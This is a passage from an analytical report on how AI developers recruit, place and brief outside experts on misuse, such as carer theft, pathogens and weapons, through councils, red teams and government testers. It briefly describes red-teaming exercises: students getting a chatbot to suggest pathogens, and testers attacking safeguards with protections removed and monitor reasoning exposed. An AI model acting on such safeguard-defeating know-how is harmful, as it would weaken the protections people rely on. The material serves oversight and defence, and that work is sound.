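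The company has less need for outside experts on break-ins, even though these add the most loss, because its own investigators have followed the groups behind them for years and can support their estimates with cases. Its biologists have tested the underlying model and can at least explain how they arrived at their guess. The figure of 2,000 dishonest carers has less support, because it came from someone on the fraud team, whose cases all involve strangers with stolen cards.

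If the real number is 6,000, the added loss from carers rises to $12 million and the threat moves from second place to first, even if nothing else in the table changes. This is the threat that needs an outside expert, because the company's priorities depend on a number that nobody inside can defend.

Experts also disagree most about numbers of this kind. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors for one kind of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The experts' estimates of AI's effect varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. This must be partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while a head count can be almost any size. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures at this stage. They publish the figures so that experts can find out where they disagree,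 which is also the best use for the company's table.

The company can now write a request that a recruiter could act on. It wants someone who has investigated thefts by carers and relatives, perhaps for a bank or a social services department. This person should estimate how common such thefts are, explain what usually gives the thief away, and judge whether the agent would make the thief less likely to be caught. The company will use the answer to decide whether the agent may telephone banks when the product is released.

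A company sometimes needs an outsider even when its staff know the subject. Goldstein and Sastry warn that employees may fall into groupthink, run out of time, or play down a risk because they believe the company wants to release the product. The company might ask an independent adviser to check its figures for break-ins. It could choose among many competent people for that job, and should care most about whether the adviser is free to disagree.

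### Exaggerated threats and unimagined ones

In 2023, Soice and colleagues reported an exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Policymakers and journalists took notice, but as Goldstein and Sastry point out, the exercise did not test whether the chatbot was more useful than Google. It showed that this kind of misuse was plausible, and many people treated it as evidence of how much the chatbot would help. Later studies that did make a comparison had mixed results. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so neither the exercise nor those studies show what current models can do, but it is still easy to mistake a plausible threat for a demonstrated one.

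The opposite mistake is to overlook a threat. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of someone using an AI agent that can speak and has access to a radio to interfere with air traffic. If nobody thinks of this, nobody will test whether the agent could do it or whether pilots would be fooled.

A company can overestimate one threat while overlooking another. According to Goldstein and Sastry, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviets would break into American networks. That did not happen, but criminals did use encryption to hide their crimes, including the sexual abuse of children.

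Exaggerating a threat is easier to correct than failing to imagine one. Once a threat is on the list, someone can compare the system with existing tools and find that it adds little, but nobody can assess a threat that was never listed. It therefore makes sense to add threats readily and be strict about which ones stay. A company could talk for an hour each with a dozen people who know different kinds of victims and offenders, then pay for a full assessment of only one or two threats. However, a longer list takes up more of the experts' scarce time, and testers can seldom prove that a system is unable to do something, so some threats will be hard to rule out.

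Specialists help find threats but may overrate those in their own field. One reason is what Goldstein and Sastry call mirroring, the assumption that adversaries will misuse a system as the analyst would. An expert in sophisticated attacks who makes this assumption will imagine a sophisticated attacker. Experts also spend their days on cases from one field, so they have little chance to compare its threats with others. Anyone who sells advice about a threat also has a financial reason to judge it serious.

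The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Data & Society, two American non-profits, warned of a similar problem in their comments on the first draft of the NIST guidelines. They wrote that a red team made up only of experts in complex cyberattacks might neglect simple phishing, in which the attacker tricks someone into giving up a password, and that a team of experts in gain-of-function research might not consider how someone could use a model to spread false information during an outbreak. These examples are hypothetical, and the two groups do not show how often real red teams miss threats in this way. But the risk is plausible enough that a company should be wary of a specialist who cannot name any threat in their field that the company can ignore.

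### Whose expertise counts

CDT and Data & Society argued that the harm from misuse depends on who has access to a model, what those people want, and how well society can withstand the damage. They said AI experts are not trained to judge these things, and recommended consulting social scientists, public health experts, advocacy groups and the people attackers are likely to target, as well as a wider mix of technical specialists, from the first plans for a model until after its release. For example, a social psychologist could explain why a deception works, and an epidemiologist could explain how a biological threat would develop once it reached a community.

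They also argued that people who know the victims can spot harm caused by the safeguards. Automated filters for training data often remove images of LGBTQ+ people disproportionately. If a tool for detecting fake intimate images works badly on the same people, it will fail a group that such abuse often targets. Weapons specialists and most engineers would have no reason to notice this.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that developers should first test whether a model makes a pandemic more likely, because nobody can test for every possible biological accident or crime. It singled out models that would make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or to create new pathogens that could cause pandemics. Once such an outbreak had begun, there might be little chance of stopping it from spreading around the world. The center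 agreed that other biological harms also need governing.

Each organisation recommended the kind of expert it knows best. A biosecurity centre put pandemics first, while a civil liberties group and a social research institute asked for advocates and social scientists. Their recommendations are still worth considering, but a company should expect its own advisers to favour their own fields too, and should not let one of them draw up the whole list.

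The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Johns Hopkins argument is about which biological threats to test first, while CDT and Data & Society were mostly discussing who should take part. A company could put pandemics first and have an epidemiologist on the team. The positions conflict when the company can afford only one assessment and must choose between one on the pathogen and one involving carers.

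The table isn't enough to make that choice, because no expert can reliably tell a 1.2-in-a-million chance of a successful pathogen attack from a 4-in-a-million chance. If the agent raised the chance to the higher figure, the added loss would be $15 million, more than for either of the other threats.

A better argument for putting catastrophic threats first is that it is too dangerous to wait and learn about them from observed use. If the company underestimates theft by carers, it will receive complaints and can change the product. Some people will already have been robbed, which is a serious objection to relying on complaints, but most of the harm will still be preventable. After a pandemic, it may be too late for any change to help. If there is any real doubt about its biologists' conclusion that the agent adds little, the company should get an independent opinion on the pathogen before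 release.

This argument doesn't justify spending everything on catastrophes. A few days with someone who investigates thefts by carers would cost much less than a laboratory study, and could change a product the company is about to sell to thousands of families. Help with catastrophic threats may also be easier to find. The second draft of the NIST guidelines has detailed appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, but none on fraud or intimate abuse. NIST's centre offers developers voluntary testing agreements and concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A company that wants to know about dishonest carers will probably have to find an expert itself.

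## Choosing how to place advisers

The company with the errand agent has found an expert who spent years working for a bank, investigating thefts by carers. It could hire her, pay her to attack the product for a week, or give her a seat on an advisory council. If she worked for a public body, the company could ask that body to test the agent or lend her to the company. It could also let her work in its offices while an outside organisation employs her. The arrangement affects whether she sees the agent while its design can still change, and what happens if the company dislikes her findings.

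The table gives the usual terms, which a good contract can improve.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the adviser sees | When the adviser arrives | Speaking publicly | How the company can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist employee | The company, by salary | Most of what colleagues see, including plans and past cases | At any stage, even before design | Rarely without permission | Dismissal or a transfer |
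| Contracted red-team member | The company, by the project | The model or product under test | When the company calls, often near a release | Little, because of a confidentiality agreement | It stops calling |
| Advisory council | The company, by fees, or nobody | What staff choose to present | At scheduled meetings | Often free on public matters, but not on unreleased products | An e-mail or announcement |
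| Government tester or secondee | Taxpayers | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off | Before release, and sometimes continuously | Through the agency, within the limits of secrecy | It withholds the next model, or sends the secondee back |
| Embedded evaluator | Preferably an outside body | Nearly what an employee sees | During ordinary work, before and after release | As far as the contract allows | It ends the contract or cancels the login |

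### Working inside the company

An adviser who is an employee can usually see the most of the company's work. The investigator could sit with the engineers while they decide whether the agent may telephone banks, and read the complaints that arrive after the release. Fishman had a position like this at Facebook. But the company would also decide the investigator's pay and promotion, and it could sideline her without firing her, for instance by no longer inviting her to important meetings. Stamos was scolded after he briefed Facebook's audit committee, which suggests how colleagues may treat an employee who reports bad news to the people above them.

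An embedded evaluator can read many of the same files, and because she works for someone else, she still has a job if she angers the company. But she depends on the company for access to its building and computers. Most of the evaluators who entered AI laboratories in autumn 2026 study misalignment, so a company that copies the arrangement for misuse will have to look elsewhere for experts.

### Experts on call

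OpenAI hired outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). It recruited experts as needed at first, then in September 2023 invited specialists to join a standing list, the OpenAI Red Teaming Network. It offered to pay members for each project and asked for as little as five hours a year (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI chose which members to call and for which product. Members could keep publishing their own research, but they tested under a confidentiality agreement that might last indefinitely.

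*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for using outsiders, including discovering new risks, testing safeguards for gaps, and increasing public trust in risk assessments. The network suits the first two purposes well, because visiting specialists bring an outside perspective and OpenAI pays them to find flaws. It does less to justify public trust. OpenAI has published many red-team findings, but the confidentiality agreement makes it hard for a member to publish one that OpenAI leaves out. OpenAI described the network as a complement to outside audits.

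The network was also better at answering OpenAI's questions than at raising new ones. OpenAI listed 26 fields of interest, most of them academic subjects such as physics and anthropology. The list included child safety and cybersecurity but not policing, terrorism or domestic abuse, though OpenAI said it was incomplete. The published terms did not entitle members to see a product or to learn what happened to their findings, so a member with concerns about a product could hardly test them unless OpenAI asked for her help.

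OpenAI can also end the arrangement without dismissing anyone if it stops calling on its advisers, and outsiders would probably not notice. Applications closed on 1 December 2023, and OpenAI promised only to consider reopening them.

### Google's council

An advisory council is much more visible, which was part of Google's problem. On 26 March 2019, Google executive Kent Walker announced a council of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), he also promised a report on their discussions. Google ended the council on 4 April, before its first meeting, and said so in a note at the top of the announcement.

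Most of the anger was about one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on LGBTQ people, immigration and the environment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Another of the eight, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, announced that he had declined his invitation.

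Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher on the council, thought the public had lost something useful. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019), she reports that Google planned to have the members spend a full day, at least a quarter of the time it wanted from them, attacking its draft policy on face recognition. Google never meant to let them control its decisions. It told her it had looked for people who knew things its staff didn't, would speak bluntly, and could change their minds.

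Bryson may be right that the council would have tested the policy well, but it never had the chance. Google apparently told the members late who else was on the council, since Bryson mentions an e-mail that "finally revealed" the other names. The petition came after the announcement, when either dropping James or keeping her would have been embarrassing. Google had published no procedure for replacing a member, and it closed the whole council. A company that expects a dispute over who should be a member should have it in private, with the staff who will work with the council, and decide beforehand how a member can leave.

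### Twitter's council

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council lasted much longer. The company formed it in 2016, and it grew to about 100 independent organisations whose representatives advised Twitter without pay. *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022) describes groups that worked on hate speech, suicide, child exploitation and other harms. Some of these organisations knew victims whom a product team would seldom meet. The council could not make decisions for Twitter and did not review individual posts.

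After Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, the company did not consult its full Trust and Safety Council and repeatedly rescheduled the council's meetings, according to former members' *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022). On 8 December, three members publicly resigned and said that users were becoming less safe. Twitter confirmed the same day that the remaining members would meet its new head of trust and safety on 12 December. Less than an hour before that meeting, it disbanded the council by e-mail. Axios' *Twitter disbands Trust and Safety Council* (2022) notes that the e-mail was signed only "Twitter".

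Senior staff had assured members that the company still wanted their advice. The staff may have meant it, but they could not bind the new owner. A written right to be consulted might not have bound him for long either, but it would have made the weeks of silence an obvious breach.

The members also took the blame for decisions they had no power to make. Musk wrote that it was "a crime" that they had refused to act on child exploitation for years. One of the council's groups did advise on that subject, but the council had no say in how much Twitter spent on it. People then abused the members who had resigned, and members who showed Twitter's e-mail to the Associated Press asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation. A company that recruits experts on violent offenders should consider this in advance. It can publish what the council may decide, and agree to correct false statements about its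 members even after they leave.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and body cameras for police, set up an ethics board in 2018. The board had better terms than the councils at Google and Twitter seem to have had, and it spent much of its time on how officers might misuse the company's products.

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) sets out the terms on which members served. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, or $15,000 at most, and some members refused the money. Axon promised to discuss any ethically risky product with members before launching it. Members had to keep products in development confidential but could discuss them once Axon had made them public. Employees could take their concerns to a board member who served as an ombudsperson.

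Axon was cooperative but still found it hard to give its board useful notice. Its presentations took up much of the early meetings, and members once learned about a product shortly before they had to discuss it. Axon then began to send briefings in advance and to schedule meetings around its product development. The board concluded that it should ideally be involved before design begins, because later changes can cost too much.

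In the early meetings, Axon said it could not police customers' misuse of its products. The board disagreed and asked for products that were harder to misuse and easier to audit. Axon did listen on several matters, keeping face recognition off its body cameras and withdrawing a tool for collecting social media data. It also accepted nearly all of the board's ethical recommendations on a product called Fleet 3, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*.

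In 2021, Axon told the board that it planned to put Tasers on drones and robots. The members spent more than a year on the idea and designed a small trial. It would allow a drone only where an officer might otherwise have to use a gun, and a supervisor would have to approve each use of the weapon. The members then voted eight to four against even this trial.

*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) explains the vote. Police had used ordinary Tasers on young children and on people in handcuffs, and some members expected similar abuse with drones. Axon could check the police forces that bought the drones, but members who knew how police forces hire were not reassured, because officers dismissed by one force often find work at another. A study of Florida found that in an average year, just under 1,100 previously dismissed officers were working for forces in the state.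 An engineer designing a customer check could easily have missed this problem.

The four members in the minority also took the dangers seriously. Police in the United States had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the past year, and these members thought the safeguards justified a trial in a few cities.

Less than three weeks after the vote, and days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The board had never evaluated that use. Axon told the members about the plan shortly before the announcement, and they pleaded with it to wait. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that the drones could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Nine of the twelve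 members resigned on 6 June 2022.

Those nine had always known that Axon could reject their advice, but they could not accept that it had rushed ahead and broken its commitment to consult them (resigning Axon AI Ethics Board members, 2022). Their joint resignation led Axon to pause the project within days, which the vote had not done. But a board can resign together only once, and the effect was temporary. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Axon was still exploring the idea in September 2023, though it had no such drone for sale. By then, Axon had set up a new council under one of its own executive vice presidents, and the old board's reports had apparently disappeared from its website.

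The confidentiality terms worked better than the promise to consult. Because Axon had announced the drones, the former members were free to discuss them, and they published their reasons for resigning in January 2023. Under the same terms, a company can stop its advisers from discussing a product until it announces the product itself. An adviser who expects to object before launch should therefore ask for the right to say at least that a disagreement exists.

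### Anthropic's national security council

In August 2025, Anthropic formed an eleven-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. One member is David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA who also led the US Treasury's work on terrorism and financial intelligence. Another is Dave Luber, a former director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency. They presumably know a great deal about how spies and terrorists operate.

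But their task is different. Anthropic (2025) asked the council to help find valuable uses of AI for the United States and its close allies, deepen the company's partnerships with government, and support standards for responsible use in national security. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*, interpreted this as a way to secure Anthropic's position in a lucrative market. That may be too cynical, since the standards could well help prevent misuse, but most of the council's remit does concern winning and serving government customers.

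Anthropic's announcement of the council did not mention pay, length of service, notice of new products, or how a member could be overruled or removed. Members may raise misuse in private, and Anthropic may listen, but outsiders can't tell. One member, Richard Fontaine, also sits on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. The council, as Anthropic described it, does not have that power. A company that wants its advisers to look for misuse should write that into their remit.

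### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Their staff don't depend on developers for money, and they can draw on national security knowledge that most companies lack.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, in May 2025, UK AISI began trying to defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of those safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and it stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. UK AISI reported weaknesses, OpenAI made fixes, and UK AISI tested again. The two teams met about once a week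 through the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and the work continued after both launches.

This access lets testers find weaknesses faster, but real attackers would not have it, so a successful test doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same. CAISI, working separately, had early access to ChatGPT Agent and found security flaws in it after its release. All of this is OpenAI's own account of a partnership it was pleased with, so it is better evidence of what the agreements permit than of how they work when the parties disagree.

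In May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. But a government tester that is independent of the company may still depend on politicians. CAISI had no permanent legal standing, and it had just lost a director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, after White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

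Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first, which had not happened with an earlier Anthropic model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the British until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended this as the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, another recent OpenAI model, before its release.

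The block did not last long. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the US government had withdrawn its request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that the institute would regain early access. When Bloomberg asked him how long this access would last, he said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

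During the block, UK AISI still had its staff, budget and agreements, but it could not test the models in time. A developer that relies on a single government for biological testing should have a substitute ready, because a third party may also be able to stop the work.

A government can also lend a company one of its officials. The official keeps her public salary and has a job to return to, and she can learn more about the company's daily work than a tester who receives only a model. She may also know things she cannot legally tell the company, so it should find out before she arrives whether she can explain her warnings well enough for its engineers to act on them.

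### Matching the arrangement to the purpose

A company can choose by asking what it needs the adviser to do, and what would make the advice useless.

Advice on early designs helps only if it comes before engineers start building. The best adviser at this stage is therefore usually an employee, or a part-time consultant with a written right to see plans that early. Freedom to publish matters less here, because many early ideas never become products. The company with the errand agent should bring in its investigator now, while it is deciding whether the agent may telephone banks. A small council can also help find threats nobody has thought of, if it sees the plans equally early.

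Experts who test a system by attacking it before release need deep access to it, and the company should set a release date that leaves time to fix what they find. Contracted specialists suit most threats, and they should help choose the tests as well as judge the answers. Government testers are the better choice where the important knowledge is secret, as with biological weapons.

Checking whether a company keeps its promises requires someone it cannot easily punish or silence. Suppose the company tells customers that it investigates every report of theft by a carer within two days. An employee could check this but might be punished for publishing the answer, and a council would see only the cases that staff chose to present. An embedded evaluator could open the files, and she is the best choice if her contract protects her right to publish. A government tester can check claims about how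 well a model's safeguards work, but may never see how the company handles complaints.

Most companies will need more than one of these arrangements. A contractor may leave before anyone fixes the flaw she found, but an employee can make sure it gets fixed. The employee can tell an outside evaluator which records to ask for, and the evaluator can publish criticism that the employee could not publish without risking their job.

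Adding advisers also has drawbacks. Each one takes up staff time and learns company secrets, and each may assume that another is watching a particular threat. A company with a small budget could start with one specialist employee and one outside reviewer who visits twice a year, chooses which files to open, and has a written right to publish her findings about the company's promises.

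## Recruiting and briefing people with dangerous knowledge

The company with the errand agent hired its investigator from a bank, and she can tell its engineers almost everything she knows. An expert on chemical or nuclear weapons is harder to find, and a company that hires one also has to decide what the expert may explain to new colleagues and what anyone may write down.

### The 2026 advertisements

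In July 2026, Anthropic was advertising 32 jobs for people who would keep its models from helping with weapons, scams and other crimes, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). A spokesperson said the alarming job titles were deliberate, because naming the exact harm helps attract the right candidates.

Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) probably describes the broadest of these jobs. The policy manager will write threat models, design tests of what Anthropic's AI models know, look through users' activity for signs of misuse, help engineers build filters, and respond to urgent cases. Three other Anthropic postings describe narrower jobs. The analyst in *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) reads real conversations and decides whether they are research or an attempt at harm. The investigator in *Technical CBRN-E Threat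 Investigator* (2026) traces the people behind suspicious activity, and the manager in *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) decides what separates weapons development from legitimate engineering.

OpenAI has advertised similar jobs. The *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* leads tests for biological misuse and runs a programme that rewards outside researchers for their findings. The *Model Policy Manager* writes rules for how models should answer questions about chemistry and biology. The *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* builds and maintains tests of dangerous abilities.

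| Company | Work | Main experience sought | Published salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on chemical weapons and explosives | A doctorate and 5 to 8 years or more in defence against these weapons | $245,000–$285,000 |
| Anthropic | Enforcement, radiological and nuclear | Enforcing rules on a large platform; a physics or nuclear background | $245,000–$285,000 |
| Anthropic | Investigating weapons-related misuse | Deep knowledge of a field such as biodefence; data analysis with code | $230,000–$290,000 |
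| Anthropic | Policy on conventional weapons | Applied weapons expertise, for example from a military laboratory or a weapons maker | $245,000–$285,000 |
| OpenAI | Biological red teaming | At least 8 years of technical work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | $158,400–$320,000, plus equity |
| OpenAI | Policy on chemical and biological risks | Expertise in a relevant science; writing policies for AI models | $207,000–$295,000, plus equity |
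| OpenAI | Building tests of dangerous abilities | Machine-learning engineering or similar technical work | $310,000–$460,000, plus equity |

A BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished in March 2026 compared Anthropic's chemical weapons job with a "similar position" at OpenAI that paid almost twice as much. The OpenAI position appears to be the last one in the table, an engineering job that did not require experience with weapons. On these figures, OpenAI will pay more for someone who understands models than for its red-teaming specialist, who does need weapons experience and whose top salary was $320,000.

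All seven jobs are for employees, so none of them creates an independent adviser.

### Why so few people qualify

Anthropic requires its nuclear analyst to have experience enforcing rules on a large platform, but only prefers expertise in nuclear security. It may have expected to find few people with both.

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a study by the Institute for Law & AI, supports that guess. The study is about how the US government could bring in AI security experts during a crisis. Its interviewees said that people with world-class expertise in both AI and another relevant field, such as biosecurity, are "exceedingly rare".

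Most American experts in AI security work outside government. The largest share are in private companies, and the leading AI developers employ hundreds. Others work in universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres such as RAND. The government has smaller groups, including some in the national laboratories. CAISI had just over 20 staff when the institute wrote. One interviewee said that people who know both AI and biology keep leaving government.

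The institute did not count weapons experts, but Anthropic's list of useful backgrounds for its chemical weapons job (national laboratories, defence contractors and international inspectorates) suggests that many of them work for governments or closely with them. Companies are therefore recruiting from the same places that supply government testers. If a company hires the only person at a public laboratory who could have tested its model independently, the laboratory can no longer provide that check.

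DIGIT reported that Anthropic's chemical weapons job seemed to be attracting few candidates on LinkedIn. This is weak evidence that the pool of candidates is small, because people who have spent their careers on secret work may not look for jobs on LinkedIn.

A company that cannot find one person with both kinds of knowledge can pair a weapons specialist with an engineer. The institute warns that developing a shared technical language usually takes specialists longer than a crisis lasts, so the two should start working together well before a release.

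### Security clearances

A clearance is a government's permission to see secret information. In the United States, a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Only citizens can get either clearance, although the government can grant some foreigners limited access. Past drug use may disqualify candidates or put them off applying. An interim clearance can save several months, but agencies differ in how readily they grant one.

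A clearance can also lapse. A contractor generally keeps hers while she works for a cleared employer and can expect to need secret information. After more than 24 months without access, she needs a new clearance. An official who moves to an AI company with no secret work may therefore have excellent contacts who can no longer share secret information with her.

Anthropic lists an active Top Secret clearance as an advantage for its weapons investigator, not a requirement. That seems sensible, because a clearance is irrelevant to theft by carers and to most fraud and stalking, and a company that demands one for every job will exclude a large share of the people it needs. OpenAI restricts its engineering job to "U.S. persons" because of export controls, but permanent residents and refugees can pass this looser test.

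### Secrets the engineers cannot hear

Even an expert with a security clearance is not allowed to share classified information with engineers who lack one. Anthropic ran into this problem when evaluating nuclear weapons risks. In its August 2025 announcement, quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), it said the sensitivity of the information made such evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone".

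Anthropic's partner was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the two were already testing what Claude might reveal. A month before the article, President Biden had told the department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings.

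The partners next built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes the process. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, and the partners based the classifier on it. They tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts rather than real people's conversations. NNSA then checked whether it had judged the prompts correctly and helped refine it.

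This arrangement lets an agency contribute its judgement without giving all its reasons. The engineers need to know that a prompt is dangerous, but not which secret makes it so. Anthropic used the classifier on real conversations, and said in *Nuclear safeguards for AI* that early results were good and that it would offer the approach to other developers.

In preliminary tests, the classifier was 96% accurate. If that figure refers to the invented prompts, the classifier made about a dozen mistakes. The same error rate would cause more trouble in ordinary use, where very few people who ask about nuclear physics want a bomb. Suppose 10,000 people ask and ten of them mean harm. A classifier that misjudges 4% of each group would catch nine or ten of the harmful users and also flag about 400 harmless ones. Someone who can tell the harmful users from the harmless ones then has to read what they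 wrote, which is the job Anthropic advertised for its nuclear analyst.

Engineers who receive only verdicts still depend on the agency when a new kind of request appears. PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The dispute was over military and surveillance uses, not the classifier, but the Department of Energy began to review all its contracts with the company, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. Such a dispute can cut a company off from the people who are able to correct its classifier, even if it keeps the finished classifier itself.

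Anthropic takes a different approach for conventional weapons, requiring its policy manager to be able to analyse weapons rigorously "using only open sources". An expert who works this way can show engineers the evidence for a warning, and the engineers can dispute it. This probably works less well for nuclear weapons, where more of the important knowledge is secret.

### Information hazards

Misuse experts routinely create information hazards, which are risks created by spreading true information. A good threat model describes the obstacles that usually stop an attacker, and a good test of an AI model's knowledge includes the correct answers. An expert may have assembled both from public sources, so the rules on classified information might not cover them, and the company needs its own rules.

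METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a description of the rules it was using in February 2026. METR wrote them mainly to protect developers' secrets, but much of the method would also work for protecting knowledge of weapons.

METR assigns information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed, which means restricted to certain people even within METR. The level appears as a prefix on documents and chat channels, so nobody has to remember it. Staff cannot share a document outside METR unless someone has marked it for sharing. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model receive information about it and can see what it writes. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean.

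The rules also cover less obvious leaks, such as a meeting name that may appear on a screen outside the room. An employee who truthfully denies having access to one model tells the listener something about the others, and one who bets on a public prediction market may reveal what METR knows. New staff have a one-to-one training session in which a colleague plays someone asking awkward questions. METR logs and reviews slips and near misses, and openly praises people who handle secrets well.

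A company could adapt the training session for a weapons specialist. A colleague would play an engineer who asks why the filter should block a certain answer, and the specialist would practise giving a reply the engineer can use without revealing the dangerous step. The specialist also needs a briefing on how the product works and who can change it, knowledge that Fishman found lacking in many counterterrorism experts.

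Strict information silos can keep experts from combining their knowledge. Judging the chikungunya application took several kinds of expert, and under rules as tight as METR's for unreleased models, they might never have discussed it with each other. A company should therefore name someone who can bring a second expert into a restricted case within hours.

### Vetting, past employers and future ones

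Red teams often work with a model's safeguards switched off. A company that gives a chemical weapons specialist access to such a model is combining expertise and capabilities that its filters are meant to keep apart, so it should vet her more carefully than other staff. METR and OpenAI both run background checks on the people they hire. Anthropic's experience with its contractors is a reason for companies to keep records of what trusted people do with the model, even people they have vetted well.

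Conflicts of interest are more common than bad intentions. The Institute for Law & AI notes that experts who enter government from AI companies may own shares in their old employer and, on short appointments, usually expect to return to it. Experts who move in the other direction have similar ties. Anthropic wants its conventional weapons manager to have worked somewhere like a military laboratory or a weapons company, and that person will then decide what former colleagues may do with Claude.

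The job an adviser wants next can affect their independence as much as the job they had before. For example, one who hopes to return to government may hesitate to describe how governments misuse a product.

Rejecting everyone with ties to other organisations would leave few candidates. Before making an offer, a company can ask for a written list of past employers, shareholdings, current job applications and any promise to return to an old post. It can then keep the adviser away from decisions that affect those organisations. It should ask again every year, because people's plans change.

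### Strain

Anthropic warns applicants for its nuclear and investigative jobs that they may see sexual, violent or psychologically disturbing material. The nuclear analyst must be able to "maintain emotional resilience" over time, and OpenAI also wants its red-teaming specialist to be resilient. Anthropic's nuclear analyst must also share on-call duty, and its investigator may have to respond at weekends and on holidays.

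The three advertisements set these requirements for applicants but don't mention counselling, limits on exposure or a right to refuse a case, though the companies may well provide them. Secrecy probably adds to the strain, because someone who has had a bad day with such material can't describe it at home. A company should clear at least two people to see each kind of case, so that they can talk to each other and take time off. It should offer contractors the same help as employees.

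### Does the hiring itself add to the danger?

Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher and BBC presenter, objects to exposing AI to this knowledge. In the report that MyJoyOnline republished, she asks whether it is ever safe to use AI systems to handle sensitive information about explosives, chemicals and radiological weapons. She adds that no treaty or other regulation covers this work and that it is all "happening out of sight". The underlying fear, according to the report, is that AI tools will acquire information about weapons even if their makers tell them not to use it.

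Anthropic told the BBC that the chemical weapons job was like others it had already created in sensitive areas. In July, it told Axios that it hires people who understand these harms to test its systems and strengthen its defences "before a model ever goes live".

That explains why Anthropic wants the experts but doesn't fully answer Hare's question about what happens to their knowledge afterwards. That depends on how they work. An expert can question a model and grade its replies in a separate, restricted file without passing any of her knowledge to it. If her corrections and example answers go into the training data, they could add to the information the model can provide. The nuclear classifier falls somewhere in between, since it had to be trained to recognize concerning conversations, though not necessarily on how to build anything.

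Refusing to hire experts would not remove what a model has already learned from public sources, and it would make it harder for the company to find out what that is. Hare's objection is therefore stronger as an argument about how companies handle experts' knowledge than as an argument against hiring them. Anthropic's lapse with its contractors' filters is a reason to doubt that a company will keep an expert's notes where it meant to. A company could answer much of Hare's concern by stating publicly whether experts' work enters training data and letting an outsider check.

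### Experts who answer to nobody

Amre Metwally managed YouTube's policy on terrorism for nearly three years and wrote its rules on who counts as a terrorist. The power this gave him frightened him, but in *Outside Experts* (2022) he worries more about the academics, research firms and intelligence analysts who advise the platforms. Around the time he left, YouTube took a harder line on material from Hamas and Hezbollah. He thinks it did so partly to match its competitors, but mainly because these experts disagreed with him and outnumbered him.

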